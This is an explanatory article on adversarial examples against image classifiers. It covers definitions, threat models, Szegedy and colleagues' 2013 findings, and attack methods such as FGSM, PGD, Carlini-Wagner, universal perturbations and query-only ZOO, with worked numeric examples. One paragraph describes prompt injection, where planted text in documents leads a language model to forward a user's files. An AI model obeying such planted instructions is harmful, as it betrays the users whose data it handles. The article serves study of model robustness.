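# Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks: What They Are, Why They Transfer, and Whether They Threaten Financial Models

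## What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, even though the right answer has not changed. In a standard illustration, GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, correctly labels a photograph of a panda. Adding a faint, carefully computed pattern to the pixels makes the network label it a gibbon with high confidence, while a person still sees a panda. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces both images. Adversarial examples also exist for speech recognition, text and malware detection, and lenders and trading firms use models of the same general kind. Whether those models are in danger depends partly on what counts as an adversarial example, a term the literature defines loosely.

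### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one label from a fixed set. For an image, the numbers are pixel brightnesses, usually scaled between 0 and 1. For a loan application, they might be income, existing debt and years in the current job. A deep neural network is a classifier built as a chain of simpler functions, called layers. The adjustable numbers in these layers are called parameters, and training means searching for parameters that give good answers on a set of labelled examples.

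In a toy example, each picture has four pixels, and the correct label is "bright" if their values add up to more than 2 and "dark" otherwise. In every bright training picture, pixels 1 and 3 happen to be a little lighter than pixels 2 and 4, and in every dark one the reverse is true. A model could then classify the training set perfectly by learning these stripes and ignoring brightness. Its score would be s = x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄, and it would answer "bright" whenever s is positive. The picture x = (0.6, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5) adds up to 2.2, so it is bright. The model's score is 0.2, so it answers correctly, but it relies on the stripes instead of the brightness.

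The loss is a number that measures how badly the model's output fits the correct label. A common choice for a bright picture is ln(1 + e⁻ˢ), which is 0.60 here. Training lowers the loss using its gradient with respect to the parameters, which is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. An attacker can instead hold the parameters fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the input, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel changes. For this picture, that gradient is (−0.45, 0.45, −0.45, 0.45), so the loss rises if pixels 1 and 3 darken and pixels 2 and 4 lighten.

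Adding d = (−0.06, 0.06, −0.06, 0.06) to the picture gives (0.54, 0.56, 0.54, 0.56), which still adds up to 2.2 and is still bright. But the model's score falls to −0.04, the loss rises to 0.71, and the model classifies the picture as "dark".

### How large is a change?

*Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) sets out the three measures of size, or norms, that recur in the field. To see how they differ, we can compare the perturbation d above with a second one, e = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0).

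- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square the changes, add them, take the root.
  For d it is √(4 × 0.06²) = 0.12; for e it is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any single number.
  For d it is 0.06; for e it is 0.4.
- L0 is the count of numbers that changed at all.
  For d it is 4; for e it is 2.

The change e is much larger than the other by the first two measures, but smaller by L0. An attacker with a limit on L-infinity can change every pixel slightly, while one with a limit on L0 can change a few pixels completely.

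### The definition, and the clause that matters

Write f for the model and c for the true labelling, the function that gives the correct answer for every input. Let x be an input that the model gets right, and let ε be a stated limit. Then x + d is an adversarial example if

1. the size of d is at most ε,
2. c(x + d) = c(x): the true answer has not changed,
3. f(x + d) ≠ c(x + d): the model's answer is wrong.

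The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives almost the same definition. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) adds that x + d must be a legitimate input, so no pixel can exceed the maximum brightness. It also drops the requirement that the model be right about x, so any input the model already gets wrong counts as an adversarial example with d = 0. The requirement is worth keeping because an attacker could otherwise claim success without changing the image, as *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for human evaluation of attacked images, explains.

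A computer can check the first condition instantly but not the second, because nobody can run c, which is why a model is needed. Many formal definitions therefore leave the second condition out. The one in *SDM* (2026), a recent paper on robustness evaluation, requires only that the change stay within a size limit and that the model's answer differ from the original label. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, distinguish three definitions in use. In the first, the model's answer changes; in the second, it is wrong for the new input; and in the third, it is wrong for the original input. The three are equivalent when the model was right about the original input and the true label stays the same, as it nearly always does if the change is small enough.

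Ian Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example", argues in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that the norm limits the size of the change so that researchers can apply known labels to nearby points. Paying people to label every attacked image is slow and expensive. He rejects the usual explanation that the change should be invisible. In his view, ε should be as large as it can be without changing the true class.

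Norms are an imperfect measure of how much a change matters to a human viewer. Goodfellow measured distances between handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. The closest pair of different digits he found by L2 was a 4 and a 9, at a distance of 2.83. A 4 covered in random noise, still plainly a 4, was 4.8 from the clean original. An L2 limit large enough to allow the noisy 4 would therefore also allow changes that turn a 4 into a 9. L-infinity did better in this comparison (0.3 for the noise, 0.76 for the nearest pair of different digits), but it fails in other cases. Muthukumar and colleagues separately apply noise, motion blur and extra colour saturation to a photograph of a rose hip, each with an L-infinity size of 240 on a scale of 255. All three results still show a rose hip, but a fourth change of the same size produces a picture of something else.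 *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that hardly anyone will notice if an image is shifted sideways by one pixel, yet for most images this change is large in every one of these norms.

We can write the second condition down exactly only in artificial settings. In the model studied in *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026), the true label depends on a single direction in the input space, so a perturbation preserves the label precisely when it is at right angles to that direction. The four-pixel example works the same way, since the entries of d add up to zero and leave the total brightness unchanged. For photographs and bank records, nobody can compute the condition, so researchers use the norm as a substitute.

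### Three hard cases

A large enough perturbation changes people's answers too. If the attacker has in effect redrawn the 4 as a 9, the correct answer has changed and the image is not an adversarial example, whatever the model outputs. A model that still outputs "4" is now wrong, so Muthukumar and colleagues warn that requiring a stable answer over too wide a region forces mistakes. The definition that requires only a changed answer would wrongly count the model as fooled when it correctly outputs "9".

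But people can also change their minds and be mistaken. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) concerns small perturbations that mislead people who see the image only briefly. If the correct answer were whatever people say it is, an adversarial example for people would be impossible by definition. Goodfellow's remedy, which seems right, is to treat c as a standard of correctness and human judgement as only evidence for it, though often the best available.

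Random noise, such as a speck of dust on a lens, may satisfy all three conditions, because none of them requires intent. It is more sensible to reserve the word "adversarial" for changes that somebody chose, and to treat an error under noise as proof that an adversarial example exists, since an attacker could have chosen the same d. But a model that withstands noise for years may still fail at once against an attacker who can compute a gradient, because the harmful change may be very unlikely to occur at random. In the four-pixel picture, moving each pixel up or down by 0.06 at random gives sixteen equally likely patterns, and exactly one of them fools the model. If there were a thousand pixels and every one had to move in the harmful direction, the chance would be one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

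A model may also classify a meaningless pattern, such as an image of static, as a panda with high confidence. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* handles this case by giving the true labelling an extra value, zero, for inputs that belong to no class. The second condition requires both inputs to share a real class, so the static, which has the label zero, is not an adversarial example of any input. Classifying it as a panda is still an error, and an attacker might exploit it. The error occurs partly because the model has no output for "neither".

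Goodfellow now prefers a wider definition, which counts any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, however large the change. His example is his own photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". The wider definition is closer to what real attackers do, but the narrower one makes measurement possible because it sets a stated limit on the change and requires the correct answer to stay the same.

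### Threat models and two kinds of accuracy

The limit is one of a set of assumptions called the threat model. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) divides these assumptions into those about the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives a particular wrong answer. Someone trying to get past a face-recognition lock needs a targeted attack, because the system must mistake them for a person with access. In the image experiments of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, targeted attacks needed only modestly larger perturbations than untargeted ones, and the difference was smaller for larger images.

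Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients directly, whereas a black-box attacker lacks this access. Goodfellow complains that the term "black-box" covers many different situations. One black-box attacker can send the model thousands of queries and see its probabilities, another sees only the final label, and a third cannot query it at all. Even a black-box attacker always knows something. Biggio and Roli observe that anyone attacking an image classifier knows the task and that the inputs are pixels, and so has a fair idea of the training data.

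The limit on d describes the attacker's capability, and it need not be a norm. Gilmer and colleagues match looser limits to plausible attackers. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop or re-film the picture freely, as long as the audience can still enjoy the fight. A malware author can rewrite any code as long as the program still does its damage. The strictest rule allows only changes that no human could detect, made to an input that the attacker did not choose. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system in which an attacker would have to obey this rule and found no compelling example. Records made of named columns need a different limit, which is the subject of *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019).

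Clean accuracy is the probability that f(x) = c(x) for an input x drawn at random from the data. Robust accuracy is the probability that, for such an input, f(x + d) = c(x) for every perturbation d the threat model permits. If a model labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, and for 850 of those some permitted perturbation produces an error, its clean accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 10%. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because d = 0 is always permitted. Gilmer and colleagues call it a test set attack when an attacker submits unmodified inputs and relies on the errors the model already makes.

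High clean accuracy doesn't guarantee high robust accuracy. The striped four-pixel model has a clean accuracy of 100% on pictures like those it trained on, and *Mathematical theory of deep learning* proves that a family of linear classifiers can be right on every possible data point and still be fooled near each one. Robust accuracy is also much harder to measure, since nobody can try every permitted d. A tester runs the best attack available and counts the inputs the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound, because a stronger attack may fool the model on more inputs.

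### Neighbouring problems

Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing. To make an adversarial example, an attacker alters the input to a trained model and leaves the model unchanged. The two attacks need different defences, since inspecting the training set does nothing against an adversarial example.

In ordinary distribution shift, the data drifts away from the training data without anyone intending it, as when a camera ages or a recession changes who applies for loans. Some researchers have described adversarial examples as a special case of covariate shift, a change in the inputs that should not affect the answers, such as brighter lighting in every picture. However, Serban and colleagues note that the usual remedies for covariate shift in deep networks do not help against adversarial examples. An attacker also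 violates the normal testing assumption that inputs arrive independently of one another, because an attacker who finds one input that works can send it again every day.

Prompt injection is an attack on language models that read documents, web pages or emails for a user. The attacker plants text in this material that the model treats as an instruction, such as to forward the user's files. The attack need not involve an original input, a small change to it or a single correct label. It works because the model fails to separate the text it is meant to read from the commands it is meant to follow. A model that separated them perfectly could in principle still misclassify a slightly altered image of a panda as a gibbon.

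### Before deep networks

The idea is older than the term "adversarial example". Biggio and Roli trace it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, studied how to get spam past linear filters. Spammers needed only a few well-chosen edits. They misspelled words typical of spam and added words typical of honest mail, while keeping the message readable. These edited e-mails fit every part of the definition, including that the true label stays the same, because they were still spam.

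In 2013 Biggio, Corona and colleagues published *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which used gradients to alter malicious inputs so that a trained classifier would miss them, and showed that PDF malware detectors were easy to evade. Earlier work had covered linear classifiers and a limited class of others, according to a follow-up study, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014). The gradient method also worked on classifiers with curved decision boundaries, including neural networks and support vector machines with kernels (a family popular before deep learning), even when the attacker had to train a surrogate, a stand-in for the hidden model. In one demonstration, a support vector machine classified a handwritten "3" as a "7", although any person could see it was a "3". Neural networks were harder to evade, and attacks on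 them had little success until the attackers also made their files mimic harmless ones, according to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*.

Biggio and Roli reasonably object that later papers date the whole field from the discovery of adversarial examples in deep networks, which Szegedy and colleagues made public late in 2013. That discovery was new because it combined very good models with very small changes to their inputs. Goodfellow recalls that until about then, errors in image recognition were so common that few people were interested in another way to cause them. A spammer could also rewrite as much of an email as he liked, whereas the new perturbations were so slight that people typically could not tell the altered photograph from the original.

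## What Szegedy and colleagues did in 2013

Christian Szegedy and six co-authors reported the discovery in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. The machine-learning conference ICLR (2024) named the paper runner-up for its first Test of Time award, which covered papers from 2013 and 2014. One of the paper's two findings concerns individual units, the single numbers computed inside a layer. The images that most excite one unit have no more in common than the images that most excite a random mixture of units, so a network does not seem to store its concepts in single units. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* (2014) objects that people can find a common theme in almost any collection of things, which weakens the evidence on both sides.

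Many classification methods assume that inputs very close to each other should get the same label. Szegedy and colleagues' other finding came from testing whether trained networks satisfy this assumption.

### The search for the smallest change

Take an image x made of m pixel values between 0 and 1, and a target label l that the network f does not give it. The attack looks for the shortest perturbation r that produces the target label:

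minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The true label appears nowhere in this problem, so the shortness of r has to stand in for it.

The condition f(x + r) = l is awkward for an optimiser, because a label jumps from one value to another and has no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty:

minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

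The loss is low when the network confidently gives the target label, so minimising it pulls the image towards l, while the term c‖r‖ keeps the image close to x. Szegedy and colleagues did the minimisation with box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard routine that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients and so chooses better steps than plain gradient descent. "Box-constrained" means it keeps every pixel in range. The method is practical because it solves for the pixels, not the network's parameters. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, re-implemented the attack and counted 784 unknowns for a handwritten digit and 146,523 for a photograph, at a time when networks could have hundreds of millions of parameters.

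The four-pixel model shows how the constant c affects the solution. The picture (0.6, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5) has a score of 0.2, and the model classifies a picture as "dark" once its score falls to zero. The shortest change that achieves this is r = (−0.05, 0.05, −0.05, 0.05), which has length 0.1. If the loss for the target "dark" is ln(1 + eˢ), where s is the score, the penalty form gives exactly this r at c = 1. At c = 0.8 distance is penalized less, and the solution is longer than necessary, with length 0.30. At c = 1.05 the solution is only half the required length, so the classification remains "bright".

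The attacker therefore has to search for the right c, solving the problem again for each value. Szegedy and colleagues describe a line search for the minimum c that works, but in their formula as printed, the largest c that works gives the shortest perturbation. Tabacof and Valle multiply the loss by the constant instead, so the smallest value that works is the right one. They start from a tiny constant, double it until the attack succeeds, then repeatedly halve the interval between failure and success. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) keeps the constant on the size term, squares the distance, and defines the best constant as the one that yields the nearest adversarial example.

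When the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no dips other than the lowest one, the procedure finds the shortest perturbation r, as it does for the four pixels. The loss of a deep network is not convex, so the procedure may return a longer r. It is also slow. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) wrote that this made it impractical at the time to train networks on such examples, and they offered a much faster attack.

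### What the attack did to each network

Szegedy and colleagues attacked several small models trained on MNIST digits and two large image networks. AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet competition, sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. QuocNet had learned its features from about 10 million YouTube images, and the researchers trained a classifier on those features to detect cars. They report finding an adversarial example close to the original image for every network and every image they tried.

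AlexNet labelled all the altered photographs in the published figure "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. QuocNet's classifier stopped recognising cars in altered images. Szegedy and colleagues chose the published images at random, but they reported little besides pictures for these two networks. Their systematic measurements all come from MNIST.

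Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel, √(Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²/784) for a digit of 784 pixels. Multiplying this by √784 = 28 gives the L2 length. An average distortion of about 0.06 cut the accuracy of a network with two hidden layers from 100% to 0% on its training images. A distortion of 0.062 is an L2 length of about 1.7, roughly three-fifths of the distance of 2.83 that Goodfellow found between a 4 and a 9. So the changes to digits were small but far from negligible, and Tabacof and Valle also found them more visible than the changes to photographs.

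Random noise did much less damage. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, which has an L2 length of about 28, the digits were hardly readable, but 51% still received the correct label. The adversarial perturbations were about a sixteenth as long and left none correct, so the direction of the change matters far more than its size.

The attack also worked on a linear classifier with no hidden layers, at a distortion of 0.062, about the same as for the deep networks. Stronger weight decay, a training penalty on large parameters, raised the required distortion to 0.14 but also raised the classifier's error on ordinary test digits from 7.4% to 20%.

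### Trying the same images on other networks

Szegedy and colleagues then tested the images made for one model on the others. The table shows the percentage of images that each model got wrong. The three linear classifiers differ only in weight decay. The next two models are networks with two hidden layers, one with 100 units per layer and the other with 200. The autoencoder learned to compress and rebuild digits before the researchers added a classifier.

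| Images made for | Linear, weak decay | Linear, medium | Linear, strong | 100-100 network | 200-200 network | Autoencoder | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model (unaltered) | 6.7 | 10 | 21.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0 |
| No model (random noise) | 5.0 | 10.1 | 18.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Linear, weak decay | 100 | 11.7 | 22.7 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium | 87.1 | 100 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 9.8 | 0.1 |
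| Linear, strong | 71.9 | 76.2 | 100 | 48.1 | 47 | 34.4 | 0.14 |
| 100-100 network | 28.9 | 13.7 | 21.1 | 100 | 6.6 | 2 | 0.058 |
| 200-200 network | 38.2 | 14 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder | 23.4 | 16 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 | 0.086 |

Szegedy and colleagues concluded that a "relatively large fraction" of adversarial examples fool other models. The table supports this for some pairs of models but not others. For example, the strongly decayed linear classifier misclassifies 22.7% of the first set, but it also misclassifies 21.2% of the unaltered images. The images that transferred best were also the most heavily altered, so the size of the alterations explains part of the difference between rows. Still, random noise of 0.1 caused no errors in the two networks with hidden layers, while adversarial alterations of the same size caused error rates of 35.9% and 27.3%.

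All these models had learned from the same images, and perhaps they shared only the accidents of one training set. To check, the authors split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained network A (100-100) and network B, which had hidden layers of 123 and 456 units, on one half, and network C (100-100 again) on the other. They then altered images from the separate test set, on which all three networks had errors of about 2%. Afterwards they stretched each perturbation along its own direction until the average distortion was 0.1. (They call this an increase of 40%, but going from 0.06 to 0.1 is an increase of about two-thirds.)

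| Images made for | A's error at 0.06 | B's error at 0.06 | C's error at 0.06 | A's error at 0.1 | B's error at 0.1 | C's error at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 26.2 | 5.9 | 100 | 98 | 43 |
| B | 6.25 | 100 | 5.1 | 96 | 100 | 22 |
| C | 8.2 | 8.2 | 100 | 27 | 50 | 100 |
| No network (random noise) | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

Without the stretching, transfer was weak. Images made for A caused an error of 5.9% in C, against 2.4% for comparable noise. This is unsurprising, because the attack searches for the smallest change that fools A and leaves the image only just on the wrong side of A's boundary, so C can classify it correctly even if its boundary is only slightly different.

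At a distortion of 0.1, the same images caused an error of 43% in C, against 2.7% for noise. This is strong evidence that networks trained on no common images partly share the harmful directions. But the L2 length at this distortion is 2.8, about the distance between Goodfellow's 4 and 9, so the size of the change alone no longer guarantees that the true label has stayed the same. Most of the digits were probably still legible, since Goodfellow's noisy 4 was legible at a greater distance. The two halves also came from a single collection of digits, and all three networks were small and of one type, so the test provides little evidence about an attacker with data from another source.

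If adversarial examples are more than a quirk of one network, training on them might improve a model generally. In a preliminary experiment, Szegedy and colleagues mixed a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples into the training data of a 100-100 network. Its test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The error fell only when they also generated adversarial changes to the outputs of each hidden layer. These figures are error rates on ordinary digits, so we can't tell from them whether the network had become harder to attack.

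### How far each layer can stretch a change

To see where the sensitivity might come from, Szegedy and colleagues calculated how much each layer of AlexNet can magnify a change in its input. The Lipschitz constant of layer k is the smallest number Lₖ for which

‖φₖ(x) − φₖ(x + r)‖ ≤ Lₖ‖r‖ for every x and r,

where φₖ(x) is the layer's output. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants and sets negative results to zero. The constants cancel when we subtract one output from the other, and setting negatives to zero never moves two outputs further apart. Only the matrix can stretch a change, by at most its largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which it lengthens any vector. Convolutional layers slide small filters across the image, and for these the authors computed the same quantity with a Fourier transform.

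The bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected layers. Their product, about 790,000, is an upper bound for all eight layers together. Under this bound, a perturbation of length 0.001 could move the final output by up to about 790.

A change to the input might also barely move the output, as Szegedy and colleagues made clear. Suppose one layer triples the first of two numbers and leaves the second alone, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they triple both numbers, so the true Lipschitz constant is 3, but each layer also has a constant of 3, so the product is 9. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with the first such bound for a neural network and trace much of the overestimate to this kind of misalignment. In an idealised case with random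 directions, they calculate that five layers can inflate the bound about a hundredfold. They also prove that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for two layers, so no efficient general method is likely to exist. The product takes little computation, and *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as still arguably the most popular bound for large networks, though it can be "overly conservative".

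The gap is very wide for AlexNet. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives a product of about 2,510 for the convolutional layers of another trained copy. Around 500 photographs, the largest local stretching factor was only 1.44. Changes of roughly 1% of the image's length along the most sensitive direction still fooled that network, so a network can evidently be vulnerable without stretching any change by a large factor.

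A large bound therefore does not prove that adversarial examples exist. Szegedy and colleagues add that a small bound would guarantee there are none, and they suggest penalising large bounds during training. However, the guarantee holds only if the bound is small relative to the gap between the top two scores. Dividing AlexNet's final scores by 1,000 would cut the bound to about 790 but leave every label unchanged, because the highest score would still be the highest. A further objection, from the 2014 reading notes, is that a Lipschitz constant describes the whole input space, while the puzzle is about what happens near particular images.

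### Rare but everywhere?

The findings seemed contradictory, because a network that does well on new images appears to have learned something general, yet almost every image it classifies correctly has a misclassified one very close to it. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" of extremely low probability, so a test set almost never contains one, but that these pockets are dense, like the rational numbers. There is a rational number as close as you like to any point on the number line, but the probability of picking one at random is zero.

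This was a conjecture. Szegedy and colleagues had not measured how often adversarial examples occur, and they said that they did not understand the matter deeply. Random noise fails to find the harmful directions, which fits the first half of the guess. But the comparison with rational numbers cannot be literally true. A network's scores change continuously with the pixels, so if an image's top score is clearly ahead, all sufficiently close images get the same label. Every clearly correct image therefore has a small error-free region around it, and every clearly misclassified one sits in a region of errors with some volume.

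Tabacof and Valle examined how large those regions are. They took 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers, two for digits and one for photographs, and added random noise a hundred times at each of several strengths. The images left the adversarial regions completely only when the noise was considerably stronger than the original perturbation, so the adversarial images were not isolated points. The regions around the correctly classified originals were even more stable. By then, Goodfellow and colleagues had dropped the idea of pockets and attributed adversarial examples to the networks' largely linear behaviour.

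## How adversarial examples are found

L-BFGS, the method Szegedy and colleagues used, fixes the outcome and searches for the smallest change that produces it. Many later attacks turn the problem round. They fix a size limit ε and search within it for the change that does the most damage:

maximise loss(x + d, y) subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε,

where y is the correct label. A white-box attacker can do this by climbing the loss's gradient.

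### One signed step

The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues does this in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y)).

If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, a small change d to the input raises the loss by about g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + … . An L-infinity limit applies to each input value separately, so the attacker maximizes this sum by moving every value the full distance ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The attack therefore uses only the signs of the gradient, and it needs only one gradient computation per image.

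With ε = 0.25, the method raised the error of a softmax classifier (logistic regression for more than two classes) to 99.9% on MNIST test digits. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers. Goodfellow and colleagues defend the 0.25 limit for MNIST because nearly every pixel is either ink or blank paper. That limit would be very large for a photograph. The panda needed an ε of only 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file.

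### A worked example

Suppose a logistic model with three inputs computes the score s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ − 0.7 and gives class A the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The input x = (0.7, 0.2, 0.4) belongs to class A. Its score is 0.5 and p is 0.62, so the model classifies it correctly. The attacker may change each input by at most 0.1, and we assume that changes this small never alter the true class.

The loss is −ln p, and its gradient is −(1 − p) times the weights, which is −0.378 × (2, −3, 1) = (−0.76, 1.13, −0.38). The signs are (−, +, −). Moving each input by 0.06 in the direction of its sign gives (0.64, 0.26, 0.34), which lowers the score to 0.14 and p to 0.53, so the model's answer is still correct, but only just.

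At the new point the gradient is (−0.93, 1.40, −0.47), with the same signs as before. A second step of 0.06 would give (0.58, 0.32, 0.28), but each input would then be 0.12 from its starting value, over the limit of 0.1. Projection moves the inputs to the nearest permitted point, which for an L-infinity limit means cutting each change back to 0.1. The result is (0.6, 0.3, 0.3), with a score of −0.1 and p = 0.475, so the model's answer is now wrong.

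A single step of 0.1 would have reached the same point. The gradient's signs never change in a logistic model, so the fast gradient sign method finds the worst permitted input exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and perturbations with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

### Many small steps

In a deep network the gradient can change direction as the input moves, so one long step may follow a direction that was only right at the start. Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient after every short step:

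xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(xₜ, y))),

where α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the allowed set. Kurakin and colleagues had already used repeated signed steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started the search from random points within the limit and made the method a standard test. On MNIST they took 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3, so a search that kept going in one direction would hit the limit before it finished.

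The extra steps matter most when the attack is difficult. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* compares single-step and repeated-step attacks on Inception v3, an undefended ImageNet network. Both methods always succeeded in untargeted attacks, with an average perturbation size of 0.004. When the attacker had to produce a randomly chosen label, the single step succeeded for 2% of images and repeated steps for 99%. The gap was smaller for a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, its accuracy was 56.1% under the single step, 50.0% under seven steps and 45.8% under twenty.

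Gradient climbing can also get stuck at a low local maximum of the loss. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at widely separated points, but their final losses were nearly equal. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. The experiment supports this for the networks they tested, but PGD failed badly on some later models, partly because of the loss function it usually maximizes.

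### The Carlini-Wagner attack

That loss is the cross-entropy, −ln p for the correct class. If a model is extremely confident, p rounds to 1 in the computer's arithmetic, the gradient rounds to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner ran into this problem with a defence that made a network's raw scores about 80 times larger. Their solution returns to the search for the smallest change but uses a different loss:

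minimise ‖d‖₂² + c · f(x + d), with f(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ).

Zᵢ is the raw score for class i, before the network converts scores into probabilities, and t is the target class. With κ = 0, f is the gap between the highest other score and the target's score, and it becomes zero once the two are equal. With a positive κ, the search continues until the target's score exceeds every other score by at least κ. As in L-BFGS, c balances keeping the perturbation small against reaching the target class.

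In the three-input model, class A's lead is the score s. For any c above about 0.071, the minimum is d = (−0.071, 0.107, −0.036), which has length 0.134 and moves the input exactly to the boundary. With the cross-entropy loss in the four-pixel example, a slightly wrong constant tripled the length of the perturbation. The margin loss avoids this because it stops decreasing once the target class's score matches class A's. The solution also changes the second input most because the score depends on it most, while a signed step changes all three inputs by the same amount.

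In a deep network, if c, the weight given to reaching the target label, is too large, the first steps move mainly towards that label and the search settles on a larger change than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that works. They keep each pixel between 0 and 1 by writing it as ½(tanh w + 1) and optimising w.

On Inception v3, Carlini and Wagner's untargeted changes had an average L2 length of 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool, an earlier attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest boundary. They also adapted their method to L0 and L-infinity, and all three versions succeeded on every image. They claim that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel is enough to produce any label they want on ImageNet, but their averages do not quite support this. Flipping that bit changes a pixel by one brightness step, or 0.004, while a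 random target needed 0.006 and the hardest targets 0.01. The attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, though it never took more than a few minutes per image.

### One change for many inputs

All these attacks compute a new perturbation for every input. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single v that works on most of them:

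‖v‖ ≤ ξ and P(f(x + v) ≠ f(x)) ≥ 1 − δ,

where f is the classifier, ξ the size limit and 1 − δ the desired share of images. Their algorithm builds v up image by image:

1. Start with v = 0 and a set of sample images.
2. Add v to the next image. If the label has already changed, move on.
3. If not, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that carries the image across a boundary. Add it to v and project v back within the limit.
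4. Go through the set again until v changes the labels of enough images.

The perturbations computed from 10,000 sample images, with a limit of 10 brightness steps out of 255, changed the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 unseen images, depending on the network. Even 500 sample images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, gave a perturbation that changed over 30% of labels on GoogLeNet. These figures count every changed label, including any that went from wrong to right. In a version limited by L2 length, the perturbations reached 4% of the length of a typical image, which people can often just perceive, according to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021).

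A universal perturbation is useful to an attacker who has no time to run a search for each input, because the attacker can do the long computation in advance and then simply add the result to each new input. The perturbations also worked to some extent on networks they were not made for. The one computed for the network VGG-19 changed at least 53% of labels on each of five other networks.

### Attacks that only query the model

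A black-box attacker can train a surrogate or work directly from the hidden model's answers. If those answers include probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gradient. *ZOO* (2017) nudges one input at a time up and down by a tiny h and compares the results:

gᵢ ≈ (F(x + h·eᵢ) − F(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h,

where F is a loss computed from the model's output and eᵢ changes only input i. For the three-input model this takes six queries. An image for Inception v3 has 268,203 numbers, so one full gradient takes 536,406.

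*ZOO* reduces the number of queries needed by updating 128 numbers at a time and by searching for a coarse 32 × 32 perturbation, which it enlarges to fit the image. Using at most about 384,000 queries per image, it changed the model's label for 88.9% of 150 photographs. The average perturbation was about three times as long as the Carlini-Wagner attack needed with full access to the model. In one deliberately hard case, getting the model to label a bagel as a grand piano, the attack first succeeded after about 3.9 million queries.

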